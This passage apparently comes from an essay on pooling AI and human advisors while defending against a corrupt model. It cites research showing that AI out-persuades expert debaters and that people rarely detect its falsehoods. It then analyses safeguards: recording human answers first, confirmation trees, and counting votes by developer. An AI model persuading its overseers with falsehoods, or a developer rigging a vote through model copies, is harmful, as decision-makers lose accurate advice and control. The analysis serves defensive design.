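A corrupt model that can talk to the human advisors may also persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI models and skilled human persuaders changed online participants' opinions over 18,978 text conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the policy questions and researched them for about eight hours each. Among people who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

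Knowledge of the issue gave only slight protection. The AI's advantage was 7.0 points among less informed participants (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points among better informed ones (the 75th). Participants were also almost unable to notice falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of just 0.05 with their sense that their partner had made things up. These were opinions on public policy, and a specialist judging a technical question may be harder to persuade. The effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, but this fading does little to protect a decision-maker who takes the vote the same afternoon.

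The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 50 words per message and a human writing speed, it did no better than coached debaters. A decision-maker who wants human and AI advisors to discuss a question could impose the same limit, but the discussion would be slower and provide less information.

### Keeping human answers separate

The simplest protection is to record each person's answer before they see any AI advice, and to count that answer in the vote. This loses the corrections that people make after seeing good advice, which fixed a third to a half of wrong diagnoses in the co-reasoning study. A company can recover some of these corrections by re-examining cases where a person's answer differs from a model's.

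Zöller and colleagues mention a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, which consults a second person only if the first person disagrees with the models or has low confidence. Suppose the question has two answers, people are right 75% of the time, a single model is right 80% of the time, and all of them err independently. Suppose also that the second person is consulted only when the first disagrees with the model. The first person and the model agree on 65% of questions. If the second person decides the rest without seeing either answer, the result is right 86% of the time and takes an average of 1.35 people per question. Three people voting would be right 84% of the time. But if the model is corrupt and always wrong, the procedure is right only 56% of the time, compared with 75% for one person working alone. The procedure is therefore a safe way to save labour only when the model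 is probably honest.

Recording people's first answers doesn't help if they all work from the same false document or have already asked a model privately, as roughly a third of crowd workers on text-heavy tasks reportedly do. People who judge a program from an AI-written summary depend on that AI even if they never see its verdict. Giving them the code and letting them run their own tests removes the dependence, but it takes far more of their time, and saving that time is often why the company wanted the AI.

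The collector can also count votes by group, with one vote for A's models, one for B's and one for the people. Suppose the pool has five identical models from A and one model from B, each right 80% of the time, and three people, each right 75% of the time. In a plain vote, A's five copies always outvote the other four advisors, so the result is right 80% of the time. Counting by group raises this to 91% if the groups err independently, and a corrupt developer can no longer decide the vote alone.

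Unnecessary grouping does little harm. If the nine advisors are nine independent people, each right 75% of the time, sorting them into three groups of three lowers the result's accuracy from 95% to 93%. Grouping does much more harm if the collector draws the groups wrongly. If A sells its model to another company that offers it under a new name, and the collector counts the two as separate groups, A has two of the three or four group votes.
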